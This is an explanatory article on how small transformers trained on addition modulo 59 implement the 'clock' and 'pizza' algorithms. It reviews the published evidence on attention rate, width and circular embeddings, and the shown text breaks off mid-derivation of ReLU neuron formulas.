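# Clock and pizza circuits for modular addition: one algorithm or two?

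## What are the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition?

Modular addition is addition in which the total wraps round to zero whenever it reaches a fixed number p, the modulus. Hours on a clock face work this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With p = 59, the modulus in most of the experiments on this subject, 45 + 19 = 64 wraps round to 5. Researchers train small neural networks on this problem because they have a fair chance of working out how the trained networks get their answers. With p = 59 there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and mathematicians completely understand the problem's structure. Trying to recover a network's procedure from its weights is called mechanistic interpretability, and modular addition has become one of its standard test cases.

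Researchers report finding two procedures in such networks, the clock and the pizza. Both start by placing the numbers 0 to p−1 on a circle. The clock adds the angles of the two inputs, much as a person adds hours on a dial. The pizza takes the point halfway between the two inputs and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described the clock, calling it Fourier multiplication. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then added the pizza and gave both procedures their present names.

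### The task and the network

A network for this task receives two numbers a and b and must output the number c for which a + b = c (mod p). The inputs are symbols with nothing to indicate that 7 follows 6, or that they stand for quantities at all, so the network must learn any order among them during training.

Zhong and colleagues used a small one-layer transformer, the kind of network used in current language models. The network begins with the embedding, a table with a row of 128 adjustable values for each number. Row a is the vector E_a, which represents the number a in everything that follows.

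Attention then combines the two vectors. The network receives a and b at separate positions and outputs its answer at the second, so attention has to move information about a there. It does this by transforming the vectors from both positions with learned matrices and taking a weighted sum, four times in parallel. In ordinary attention, the weights depend on the vectors, so a quantity computed from one input can multiply a quantity computed from the other. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues also built networks with constant attention, in which the experimenter fixes the weights in advance and attention does little more than add the two vectors.

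A layer of 512 neurons follows attention. Each neuron forms its own weighted sum of the incoming values, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is the only non-linear step in a network whose attention is constant. The final matrices turn the 512 outputs into 59 scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer c. The network predicts the candidate with the highest logit.

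Zhong and colleagues trained networks on a random 80 per cent of the 3,481 pairs, making 20,000 passes through them, and tested on the rest. Most runs reached 100 per cent accuracy on the held-out pairs, and the team discarded those that did not. Because all the remaining networks were equally accurate, researchers have to look inside a network to determine whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

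Each run also depends on chance, because the computer picks the initial weights, and often the training pairs, at random before training starts. A single number, the random seed, determines all these choices, so changing the seed gives the network different initial weights. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, trained 151 networks that differed only in their seeds and found that the networks learned different circles.

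### Circles and frequencies

What it means for a network to have several circles is easiest to see from the formula. In a suitable plane inside the 128-dimensional space of the embedding, the vector for the number a comes out close to

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πf/p.

The whole number f is the frequency, the number of times the sequence 0 to p−1 winds round the circle. For p = 59, the numbers occupy 59 evenly spaced slots on the circle. At f = 1 they fill the slots in their natural order. At f = 17 each number is 17 slots on from the one before, so 1 is in slot 17, 2 is in slot 34, and 4 is in slot 9, after more than one full turn. Since 59 is prime, every number still gets its own slot, and changing the frequency changes only their order. Frequencies f and p−f give the same circle run in opposite directions, which leaves 29 different frequencies for p = 59.

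A circle takes up only two of the 128 dimensions, so there is room for many, but trained networks use few. Most of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained relied on three to five frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the possible values.

Nanda and colleagues found the circles while studying grokking. A network that groks soon answers its training questions perfectly but fails on all others for a long time, then starts getting those right too, with no change in the training procedure. The team trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs for p = 113. It soon fit the training pairs, but its accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100 per cent only after around 10,000 passes through the data. Five different seeds gave the same pattern. To find out what the network had been learning in the meantime, the team used a Fourier transform to split the embedding table's variation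 from one number to the next into waves. Six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The logits were also consistent with this mechanism. A weighted sum of five cosines, cos(w(a+b−c)), one for each of these frequencies, accounted for 95 per cent of their variance. When the team deleted any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the network's error rose sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Grokking then looked less sudden than the accuracy curve suggests. The circular mechanism had grown steadily over thousands of training passes, and accuracy jumped when the network lost the answers it had also memorized.

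*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that report circular embeddings, the earliest from 2022. Not all networks learn them, however. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments with one-layer transformers, only 34 per cent of the runs that reached full accuracy passed a strict test for circular embeddings; others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves. The clock and pizza algorithms describe only the networks with circular embeddings.

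### The clock

The clock algorithm adds angles. The number a is at angle wa and the number b is at angle wb, so adding them gives w(a+b), the angle of the answer. Wrapping around needs no extra step because a full turn brings the hand back to where it was. On the circle with f = 17, for example, 45 is in slot 57 and 19 is in slot 28. These add up to 85 slots, which is one full turn of 59 plus 26 more, and slot 26 is the position of the number 5.

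A network stores the coordinates of points rather than the angles themselves, so it has to compute the sum from those coordinates. The procedure has three steps.

1. The embedding supplies (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).

2. The network multiplies coordinates of one vector by coordinates of the other and combines the products according to the school formulas for the sum of two angles:
 cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
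 sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

3. For each candidate c, it compares the resulting point with the place of c on the circle:
 cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos(w(a+b−c))

The last expression is the clock's logit. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here exactly when c equals a+b modulo p.

The third step is easy for a network because cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers that can be stored in the output weights. The second step is hard because it multiplies pairs of quantities that both vary with the input, which weighted sums alone cannot do. Zhong and colleagues say attention can do this, since it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to attention and the ReLU neurons together. They showed that weighted sums of the neurons' outputs closely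 match cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), with over 90 per cent of the variance explained. Yip and colleagues object that this describes the neurons' inputs and outputs without explaining how the neurons turn one into the other. This matters because a different mechanism might produce the same outputs.

A single circle would in principle be enough for the clock, but the number in the slot next to the right answer on the 59-slot rim gets a logit of cos(2π/59) = 0.994, against 1 for the right answer, and small errors anywhere in the network could reverse the order. Adding up the logits from several circles widens the gap, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another. With equal weight on f = 17, 3 and 44, the three main frequencies in a network that Zhong and colleagues examined closely, the right answer scores 3 and the next-highest number 1.94, so the lead grows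 from less than 0.006 to more than 1. Nanda and colleagues describe this as interference between waves, in which the cosines reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The proposed scheme for uniting the clock and the pizza starts from the same observation.

### The pizza

The pizza does without the multiplication. It begins with the same circle, and then simply takes the average of the two vectors, which is the midpoint of the straight line between them:

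½ (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb).

Constant attention can produce this, up to a change of scale, without any help from the ReLU neurons. What the midpoint reveals about a+b follows from the sum-to-product identities. Write m for half the sum of the two angles, m = w(a+b)/2, and h for half their difference, h = w(a−b)/2, so that wa = m + h and wb = m − h. Then

cos(m+h) + cos(m−h) = (cos m cos h − sin m sin h) + (cos m cos h + sin m sin h) = 2 cos m cos h,

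and in the same way sin(m+h) + sin(m−h) = 2 sin m cos h. The midpoint is therefore

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The bracketed term gives the midpoint's direction and depends only on the sum of the inputs, as addition requires. The factor in front depends only on their difference and determines how far the midpoint is from the centre. If a = b, the factor is 1 and the midpoint is on the rim. The further apart the two numbers are on the circle, the closer the midpoint is to the centre.

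The midpoint's direction gives only half the angle that the network needs, and halving an angle on a circle is ambiguous. For example, the pairs (2, 3) and (45, 19) both have the answer 5, but their plain sums are 5 and 64. On the circle with f = 17, half the angle of 5 and half the angle of 64 point in opposite directions. The factor in front also reverses the direction when it is negative. So the midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie along a line through the centre, on both sides of it. The 59 answers give 59 such lines, and grouping the points of the disc by their nearest line divides it into 118 slices in opposite pairs, hence the name "pizza".

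To identify the right pair of slices, the network needs an operation that treats a point and its mirror image through the centre alike. The absolute value does that, and two ReLU neurons suffice to compute one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues show how to get the full angle back from absolute values. They use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45 degrees: both are 1 at t = 0, 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees. In between, they differ by at most 0.17. Now take the two coordinates of the midpoint, make both positive, and subtract:

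|cos h cos m| − |cos h sin m| = |cos h| · (|cos m| − |sin m|) ≈ |cos h| · cos 2m = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b).

The half angle has doubled. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · sin w(a+b). From here the pizza proceeds as the clock does: it compares the point with the place of each candidate c, and arrives at the logit

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

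Eight neurons would be enough for this, two for each of the four absolute values, but trained networks use many more. Zhong and colleagues analyzed a network without attention and found 44 neurons for one circle, each with its own mixture of the two coordinates. When they put the point (cos t, sin t) into these neurons and weighted the outputs as the network does, they got a curve close to 8 cos(2t + 2), again a cosine of the doubled angle, shifted and enlarged.

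Yip and colleagues explained why such a crowd of neurons does the job. Each neuron responds to the midpoint's direction with a shift of its own, its phase φ, so that its output is proportional to ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)). The weight that connects it to candidate c follows cos(wc + 2φ), with a phase twice as large. If the phases spread evenly round the circle, the sum over all neurons approximates an integral that has a neat value:

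∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), taken over a full turn.

The doubling comes from the bend in the ReLU. A cosine with its negative half cut off contains a constant, the original wave, a wave of twice the frequency and some weaker waves. Output weights with doubled phases pick out the wave of twice the frequency and cancel the rest. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, which had 512 neurons and four frequencies, the sum over neurons deviated from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also reports that each neuron has a single frequency and an output phase twice its input phase.

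### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

The two logits differ only in the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which the pizza has and the clock lacks. Averaging makes this factor unavoidable. Zhong and colleagues prove that every linear combination of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that treats the two inputs alike contains cos(w(a−b)/2). For a given pair of inputs, the factor is the same for all 59 candidate answers, so a pizza using a single circle and perfect arithmetic would always choose the same answer as a clock. The factor changes how far that answer's logit exceeds the others.

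The lead shrinks to zero for two numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum, and the centre belongs to no particular slice. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at p = 59 some pairs miss by only half the spacing between adjacent numbers. A real network doubles the angle only approximately, so it cannot be expected to tell the midpoints of these pairs apart.

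For the pair (45, 19), a−b = 26. At f = 17, the two numbers are 29 slots apart, nearly the 29.5 that would make them exactly opposite. The factor |cos(π · 17 · 26/59)| is therefore only about 0.03, which reduces the right answer's lead over the next candidate from 0.006 to 0.00015. The factor for this pair is much larger at the other two frequencies in the network of Zhong and colleagues, which compensates for the weak signal at f = 17.

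| Frequency | Slot of 45 | Slot of 19 | Slots apart | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 57 | 28 | 29 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 17 | 57 | 19 | 0.53 |
| 44 | 33 | 10 | 23 | 0.34 |

With equal weight on the three circles, the correct answer, 5, scores 0.03 + 0.53 + 0.34 = 0.90. The next-highest scores are 0.82, for 25 and 44. The lead is about 0.07, roughly five hundred times the lead from the circle with f = 17 alone. It is still far smaller than the clock's lead of more than 1 on the same three circles, so using three circles only partly solves the problem, and the pair remains one of the harder ones for a pizza.

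The other circles also have blind spots, but for different pairs. The factor drops to 0.03 at f = 3 for pairs that differ by 10, and at f = 44 for pairs that differ by 2. But the factor is 0.93 at f = 17 for a difference of 10, and 0.95 at f = 3 for a difference of 2. In a sum over several circles, the factor therefore acts as a weight, and the answer for each pair comes mainly from the circles on which its two numbers are close together.

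Zhong and colleagues saw the effect when they removed parts of a trained pizza network's embedding. With only one circle left, overall accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and accuracy at particular values of a−b was zero. With the embedding's six largest directions, which hold three circles, overall accuracy was 91.4 per cent.

They also found a second remedy in the same network. Each of its three main circles had a companion with twice the frequency. Numbers that are nearly opposite each other on a circle become neighbours when all the angles double: at f = 34, the companion of f = 17, the number 45 is in slot 55 and the number 19 in slot 56. On the companion circle the average of the two vectors is

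cos(w(a−b)) · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)),

where w still belongs to the main circle. The angle is already the full one, so no doubling is necessary. The network uses this average with a minus sign, which gives each candidate a contribution of −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)). For nearly opposite numbers w(a−b) is close to half a turn, its cosine is close to −1, and the contribution favours the right answer at almost full strength, precisely where the main circle has nothing to offer.

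Removing the companions at the end of training hardly affected this network, which still answered 99.7 per cent of the pairs correctly. In another analysis of a network with constant attention, removing such a circle after 600 passes through the data had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that companions form early to cover the blind spots and lose their role later, as the pressure towards small weights prunes the network. Yip and colleagues found a related correction inside individual neurons, many of which carry a weak second wave at twice their main frequency.

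### The dispute

Zhong and colleagues regard the clock and the pizza as qualitatively different algorithms because the clock multiplies while the pizza takes absolute values, their logits follow different formulas, and changing the strength of attention or the width of the network can switch a network from one to the other. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, define the algorithm at a higher level. They regard both as ways of carrying out one plan, in which several frequencies each narrow down the answer, and compare them to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) report that networks with ordinary attention, where the clock would be expected, feed their neurons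 the same averaged vectors as the pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. The idea of a common plan allows for both mechanisms in trained networks, but this last claim, if it holds, rules out the clock arising there naturally.

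## What was the evidence that attention and width decide between them?

The claim that attention and width decide between the clock and the pizza comes from one set of experiments that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023. They examined two trained networks closely, defined two measurements of how they differed, and applied these to many networks trained at other settings. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* calls the result influential because it seemed to contradict the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on the same data recover the same solution. If tiny networks could solve one simple task by unrelated methods, finding the circuits inside larger models might be much harder than researchers had expected.

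Two groups, McCracken and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, have contested the result since 2025, both after re-examining networks that the original team released. But several findings in the 2023 paper already fit poorly with a clean split between clock and pizza circuits.

### Two example networks

Model A and Model B are the same one-layer transformer, except that Model A has constant attention and Model B has ordinary attention. The circles at f = 17, 3 and 44 used above to illustrate the pizza's blind spots come from Model A.

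Zhong and colleagues trained both with AdamW, a standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, for 20,000 passes through the data (epochs). Each pass made one adjustment, using all the training pairs at once. A strong weight decay, set to 2, pulled every weight towards zero. At a learning rate of 0.001, this removes 0.2 per cent of a weight per adjustment, so a weight that contributes nothing to the answers halves about every 350 passes. The findings therefore concern networks trained under heavy pressure to eliminate unnecessary weights.

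### Gradient symmetricity

Gradient symmetricity compares how the two inputs influence a logit. The gradient of a logit with respect to E_a is a list with one number for each coordinate of E_a, giving the rate at which the logit changes when that coordinate changes. E_b has a list of its own. The cosine similarity of the two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With Q for the logit of candidate c given the inputs a and b, the measurement is

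s = average of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b) over a set of triples (a, b, c).

The team used 100 random triples out of a possible 205,379 to save computing time. Model A scored 99.37 per cent and Model B 33.36 per cent.

The clock's formula leads one to expect unequal gradients, because it multiplies coordinates of E_a by coordinates of E_b. The effect of changing E_a then depends on b, and the effect of changing E_b depends on a. For a single circle, differentiating the clock's logit gives

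∂Q/∂E_a = (cos w(c−b), sin w(c−b)) and ∂Q/∂E_b = (cos w(c−a), sin w(c−a)).

The angle between these two vectors is w(a−b), so their similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs. A network that followed the clock's formula exactly would score about 0, give or take 0.07 from the random sampling of 100 triples. Model B's score of 0.33 is far too low for a network that treats its inputs alike, but clearly higher than an exact clock's score.

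Model A's score of 99.37 per cent is less informative than it looks. Constant attention adds the two vectors before any neuron acts on them, and they are treated unequally only because a skip connection also carries the second number's vector past the attention step unchanged. Without that connection, the logits would depend on E_a and E_b only through their sum, so the two gradients would be identical whatever the network had learned. The score does confirm that Model A cannot be multiplying its inputs as a clock does, but fixing the attention had already largely settled this.

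### Distance irrelevance

The other measurement uses only the logit of the correct answer. In a pizza this logit contains the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and in a clock it does not. Zhong and colleagues grouped the 3,481 pairs by their difference a−b, took the standard deviation of the correct logit within each of the 59 groups, and compared the average with the standard deviation over all pairs:

q = (average standard deviation within groups of equal a−b) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

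If the correct logit depends only on a−b, it does not vary within a group, and q is 0. If a−b makes no difference, each group varies about as much as the whole, and q is close to 1. Model A's q was 0.17 and Model B's was 0.85. If all groups vary to a similar degree, a−b accounts for a share 1−q² of the variance in the correct logits, or roughly 97 per cent for Model A and 28 per cent for Model B.

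A low q is good evidence of the pizza's output pattern, but a high q is harder to interpret. In an exact clock, the correct logit is the same for every pair, so both standard deviations are zero and q is undefined. A real clock network has a q only because it is imperfect, and a high q means that its imperfections depend little on a−b. Any other method whose imperfections depended as little on a−b would score just as high.

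The team therefore treats low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza and uses high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. In their main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1, so the two measurements seldom give conflicting results for pizzas. The team identifies clocks by low gradient symmetricity, which is a less direct test. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later recomputed both measurements over all triples and found that neither always separates networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention.

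### Isolating single circles

The logits of a trained network mix contributions from several circles. To study one circle at a time, Zhong and colleagues kept only two principal components of the embedding table, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and left the other weights unchanged. In both networks, the embeddings formed a circle along the two remaining directions.

Model A then failed at the values of a−b where the pizza algorithm has blind spots, while Model B was equally accurate at every value of a−b. With three circles left, Model B still answered all pairs correctly, but Model A could not.

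With a single circle left, Model B's correct logits rose and fell with a+b, which the clock's formula does not predict. The team conjectures that Model B adds the angles almost without error and loses precision only when it compares the result with the candidates. All pairs with the same sum would then share the same error, which would explain the pattern. Still, the clock's formula describes Model B's isolated circles less exactly than the pizza's formula describes Model A's.

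For Model A, the team could measure the match by isolating each of the three main circles and calculating how much of the variance in all 205,379 logits each formula explained.

| Circle in Model A | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| f = 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| f = 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| f = 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The clock's formula would fit even a perfect pizza fairly well, because both formulas contain cos(w(a+b−c)). Over a full turn |cos| averages 2/π and its square averages ½, so the correlation between the two formulas is 2√2/π, or 0.90. The clock's formula would therefore explain about 80 per cent of the variance in a perfect pizza's logits. Model A's figure in the middle column, about three-quarters, is slightly lower than that, so these numbers give no evidence that Model A is partly a clock.

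They do leave open how the network produces its logits. Yip and colleagues point out that Zhong's team checked the doubling of the angle by running every possible input through the layer of neurons and looking at the outputs, treating the layer as a black box. Zhong's team is open about this choice, and defines the pizza by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| in its output, not by the circuit that computes it. Under that definition, Model A is plainly a pizza. Showing that Model A and Model B work differently would require comparing their internal parts, and the paper's main text doesn't even include a table of fits for Model B.

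The team analysed the internals of one pizza network, the one without attention that devotes 44 neurons to a single circle. It has two layers of neurons, but the second ReLU was unnecessary, since removing it left accuracy at 100 per cent and slightly reduced the error. Most neurons in the first layer drew on a single circle and passed their output to the matching circle among the candidates, so each circle ran its own pizza algorithm with little interference from the rest. This is better evidence about mechanism than a fit to the logits, but it comes from only one network, in which attention could not have played any part.

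Model A's companion circles are a further sign that it uses the pizza algorithm, since a clock has no blind spots for them to cover. With the companions isolated, their formula explained 97.2 to 97.7 per cent of the variance in the logits. But the three companions alone answered only 16.7 per cent of the pairs correctly. They are better evidence of how Model A developed than of how the finished network gets its answers.

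### The sweep over attention rate and width

To see what tips a network one way or the other, Zhong and colleagues built networks that lie between Model A and Model B. Ordinary attention assigns each position a weight m that depends on the inputs. The team replaced it with

αm + (1 − α),

where α, the attention rate, is a number from 0 to 1 that the experimenter chooses. At α = 1 the network uses its own attention weights. At α = 0 every weight is 1, whatever the inputs are. Halfway between, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.95 and 0.55. Lowering the rate narrows the range over which the inputs can change the weights, and with it the scope for attention to multiply one input by the other.

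One batch of one-layer networks had width 128 and random attention rates between 0 and 1. Another batch also had random widths, between 32 and 512. A one-layer network of width d has d-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads of d/4 dimensions each, and a layer of 4d neurons, so each network in this batch had between 128 and 2,048 neurons. The networks in the last batch had two, three or four layers and width 128.

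Most networks with circular embeddings had either low gradient symmetricity, like Model B, or low distance irrelevance, like Model A. Pizzas were more common at low attention rates and clocks at high ones. In wider networks, the switch to clocks happened at a higher attention rate. On a plot of attention rate against width, the boundary between the two regions was close to a straight line.

The team attributes this to the relative strength of attention and the linear layers, which only form weighted sums. A high attention rate lets the network multiply readily, which favours the clock. At a low rate the weighted sums dominate, and adding the two vectors leads to the pizza. A wider network has larger vectors and more neurons, but each attention head still assigns only one weight to each position. Extra width therefore strengthens the linear layers more than attention, so a wider network needs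 a higher attention rate to compensate.

The sweep supports part of this account. The experimenters drew the attention rate and the width at random for each run, so a consistent difference between high and low rates is unlikely to have come from some other setting. The two settings do affect the measurements, but some of the effect on gradient symmetricity is built in, because constant attention forces that score towards 1. Distance irrelevance is the more reliable measure, because fixing the attention does not fix its value in the same way.

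The sweep cannot test the explanation for the effect of width, because embeddings, attention heads and neurons all grew together and any of them could have moved the boundary. Separating their effects would require networks in which, for example, only the number of neurons grows.

The one-layer experiment also produced clocks, pizzas and a changeover between them in three other set-ups: with GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU; with a separate embedding table for each input; and with an equals sign added after the two numbers. With separate tables, the two sets of circles often lined up with each other during training. So the pattern does not depend on one particular activation function or input format, at least for small transformers trained to add modulo 59.

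### Cut-offs and in-between networks

The boundary line in Zhong and colleagues' plots depends on cut-offs that they chose by hand. They sorted the runs by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98 per cent and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6, then fitted the line by logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Their text, however, gives the typical range of distance irrelevance as 0 to 0.4 for a pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a clock. A network that scores 0.5 is therefore in the clock's typical range but falls on the pizza side of the 0.6 cut-off used to fit the line. Another version of the paper puts the border at 0.5. Under the conversion given above, cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 require a−b to account for about 84, 75 and 64 per cent of the variance.

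Logistic regression on attention and width also always produces a straight boundary, whether the runs change abruptly there or gradually. The paper is inconsistent about which happens. Its introduction describes sharp transitions between the algorithms, but its results section describes a "continuous phase change" and infers from it that some networks may be hybrids.

Zhong and colleagues raise the possibility of a hybrid network that runs some of its circles as clocks and others as pizzas. Such a network would not threaten the distinction, because each circle would still be one or the other. A network in which every circle behaved halfway between clock and pizza would be harder for their view, because the two names would then mark the ends of a scale. Both measurements give one number for a whole network, so an intermediate score fits either case. Isolating each circle in a network with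 such a score would help to tell the two cases apart.

The boundary between clocks and pizzas rises with width, so a wide enough network should learn the pizza even with full attention (an attention rate of 1), where one would otherwise expect a clock. The team tried this at width 1024, twice the largest width in the sweep, and obtained a pizza "after several tries". This one example shows that a network with full attention doesn't have to become a clock, but not how often wide networks become pizzas. The need for several tries suggests that the outcome depends on the random seed as well as the settings.

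The team also followed a network with full attention through its training. Early on, its correct logits had a pizza-like dependence on a−b, which the team describes as fading gradually as training continued. The network may have started with the pizza, which is easy to build from sums, and replaced it with the clock once attention had learned to multiply. But a single mechanism that slowly reduced its dependence on a−b would produce the same fading. Deciding between these readings would require following the neurons during the change, not just the logits.

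### Networks without clean circles

The plots that show the boundary leave out most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues kept only those with circular embeddings. To measure a network's circularity, they took the four largest principal components of its embedding table, computed how much of each one a single wave accounts for, and averaged the four results. A network counted as circular if it scored at least 99.5 per cent. Model A and Model B both score about 99.8 per cent.

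| Layers | Share of runs with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The clear division into clocks and pizzas therefore describes about a third of the one-layer networks and roughly a tenth of the deeper ones. The plots became noisier when the team put the other one-layer networks back in. The filter may also remove more networks in some regions than in others, since the team reports non-circular networks at low attention rates, on the pizza side of the boundary.

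These shares probably understate how common circles are. If two circles in a network are equally large, principal component analysis may not separate them, and each component can mix two frequencies. An equal mix scores only 50 per cent, even though the embedding consists of perfect circles. Some of the rejected networks could therefore be ordinary clocks or pizzas that the test failed to recognize. The networks with lines or looping curves clearly were not, and the team leaves the question of how they work for later study. The sweep does not establish that every network that learns modular addition must be a clock, a pizza or a mixture of the two.

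### Networks with no attention at all

If attention produces the clock, networks without attention should not look like clocks. Zhong and colleagues trained several such networks, made only of an embedding table, linear layers and ReLU neurons. Most of them add E_a and E_b and pass the sum on. One design instead concatenates the two vectors, so every neuron can weight the coordinates of E_a and E_b separately.

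| How the inputs enter | Layers of neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors added, one shared table | 1 | Less pizza-like than with two layers |
| Vectors added, separate tables | 1 | Much the same as with a shared table |
| Vectors added, one shared table | 2 | Lower distance irrelevance, more often circular |
| Vectors concatenated, one shared table | 1 | Very high distance irrelevance, more often non-circular |

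In the networks that add the vectors, a second layer made the pizza pattern stronger, which the team attributes to the additional linear layer. So the strength of the pattern depends on the rest of the design, even in networks built to pass on only the sum of the vectors.

The concatenating networks have no attention with which to multiply the inputs, yet the correct answer's logit depends very little on a−b, as one would expect of a clock. High distance irrelevance therefore does not prove that attention has multiplied the inputs, since a single layer of ReLU neurons can produce it too. When the team isolated the circles of one concatenating network, they found a pattern similar but not identical to Model B's, and did not investigate further. Giving each input its own embedding table while still adding the vectors made almost no difference, so in these one-layer networks the change in behaviour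 comes from whether the network adds the two vectors before passing them to the neurons.

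## Can one kind of neuron produce both output patterns?

In the concatenating networks, ReLU neurons must remove the dependence on a−b without attention. A short calculation shows how they can do this. Starting from a single type of neuron, it gives either the pizza formula or the clock formula, depending on how the neurons' phases are distributed.

### The simple neuron

McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if its pre-activation is one cosine in a plus one cosine in b, both at the same frequency. With ReLU as the non-linear function, its output is

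ReLU(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)),

and the weight that connects it to candidate c is cos(wc + φ + ψ), apart from a positive scale factor. The phases φ and ψ differ from neuron to neuron. At f = 1, for example, a neuron with φ = −10w and ψ = −20w responds most strongly to a = 10 and b = 20, and its output weight is largest for c = 30. Each neuron thus contributes most to the sum of the two numbers to which it responds most.

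The difference between the phases, ε = ψ − φ, depends on how the inputs reach the neuron. If the network adds E_a and E_b first, every neuron applies the same weights to both, so ε is zero. If each input has its own weights, ε can take any value. McCracken and colleagues report that the first-layer neurons of trained networks fit this model well, with or without attention.

### The product inside a square

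The clock needs products of a coordinate of a and a coordinate of b, and Zhong and colleagues looked to attention for them. A neuron can supply them too, most visibly if it squares its pre-activation instead of applying ReLU. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, solved this case. Write x for wa + φ and y for wb + ψ. Then

(cos x + cos y)² = cos² x + cos² y + 2 cos x cos y
 = 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x+y) + cos(x−y).

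The product 2 cos x cos y has become the last two terms, and cos(x+y) contains the sum of the inputs. Multiplying it by the output weight cos(wc + φ + ψ) gives

½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½ cos(w(a+b+c) + 2φ + 2ψ).

The first part no longer contains phases, so it is the same for every neuron and adds up when the network sums over neurons. All the other terms still contain phases. Gromov draws φ and ψ independently at random, so these terms vary in sign and largely cancel in the sum. This leaves ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) per neuron, so a network without attention produces the clock's logit at half size.

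Gromov also trained such networks and found periodic weights, with output phases close to φ + ψ. The trained networks needed fewer neurons than the formula with random phases, because training arranges the phases to cancel better than random ones do. Yip and colleagues object that this evidence does not show that trained networks use the formula.

A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026), gives a separate reason to expect these weights. It applies to two-layer networks with squared activation and at least 4(p−1) neurons, or 232 for p = 59. If the weights make the right answer's smallest lead over the wrong answers as large as possible, every neuron must be simple, its output phase must equal φ + ψ, and every frequency must occur. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* notes that the theorem relies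 on a non-standard penalty on large weights, so it does not directly describe ordinary training.

With equal phases, two of the unwanted contributions no longer cancel. The terms ½ cos 2x and ½ cos 2y leave ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) and ¼ cos(w(2b−c)), and the average per neuron becomes

½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))
 = ½ (1 + cos(w(a−b))) · cos(w(a+b−c))
 = cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

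This is the pizza's logit with its factor squared. The first line shows that the dependence on a−b arises because the network adds evidence for 2a and 2b to the evidence for a+b. For the pair (45, 19), the false candidates are 31 and 38. With all 29 frequencies at equal strength, each false candidate scores about half as much as the right answer, 5. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* therefore calls the output a "flawed indicator function", one that marks the right answer imperfectly.

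### Deriving both formulas with ReLU

ReLU does not expand into a few terms as squaring does, but averaging over the phases gives an equally simple result. The calculation assumes an idealized network whose neurons have no added constant (bias), share one frequency and one size, and have output phases of exactly φ + ψ. It also assumes enough neurons for the phases φ to cover the circle evenly at each value of ε.

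1. Turn the sum of cosines into a product:
 cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ + ε) = 2D cos θ,
 where D = cos((w(a−b) − ε)/2) and θ = w(a+b)/2 + φ + ε/2.
 The difference of the inputs is now in D and their sum in θ.

2. Express the output weight through θ. Since 2θ = w(a+b) + 2φ + ε,
 cos(wc + 2φ + ε) = cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)).

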